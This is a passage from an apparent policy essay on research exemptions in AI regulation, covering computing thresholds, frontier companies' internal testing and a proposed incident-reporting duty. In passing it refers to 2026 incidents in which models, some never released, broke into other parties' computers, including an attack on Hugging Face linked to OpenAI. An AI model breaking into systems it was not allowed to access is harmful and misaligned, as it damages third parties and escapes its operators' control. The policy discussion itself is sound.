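Companies could use the same freedom for work that isn't much like academic science. A frontier company can describe months of internal use as development, or a preview for selected customers as evaluation. It also has far more money and computing power than a university, so its experiments can do more damage. The incidents of 2026 support this concern, since some of the models involved had never been on sale.

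Most universities fall below the computing thresholds and so don't need an exemption, which weakens the case for exempting frontier companies' research. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a specialised biology model is, so a model trained with little of it could fall outside all three laws even though it should be tested.

Separating documentation from incident reporting would help. Requiring laboratories to document every experiment for regulators would be expensive and would mostly produce paperwork about harmless models. A duty to report when one of their models breaks into somebody else's computers would cost most universities nothing, because their models would almost never do this. It would also remove much of the doubt about whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face.
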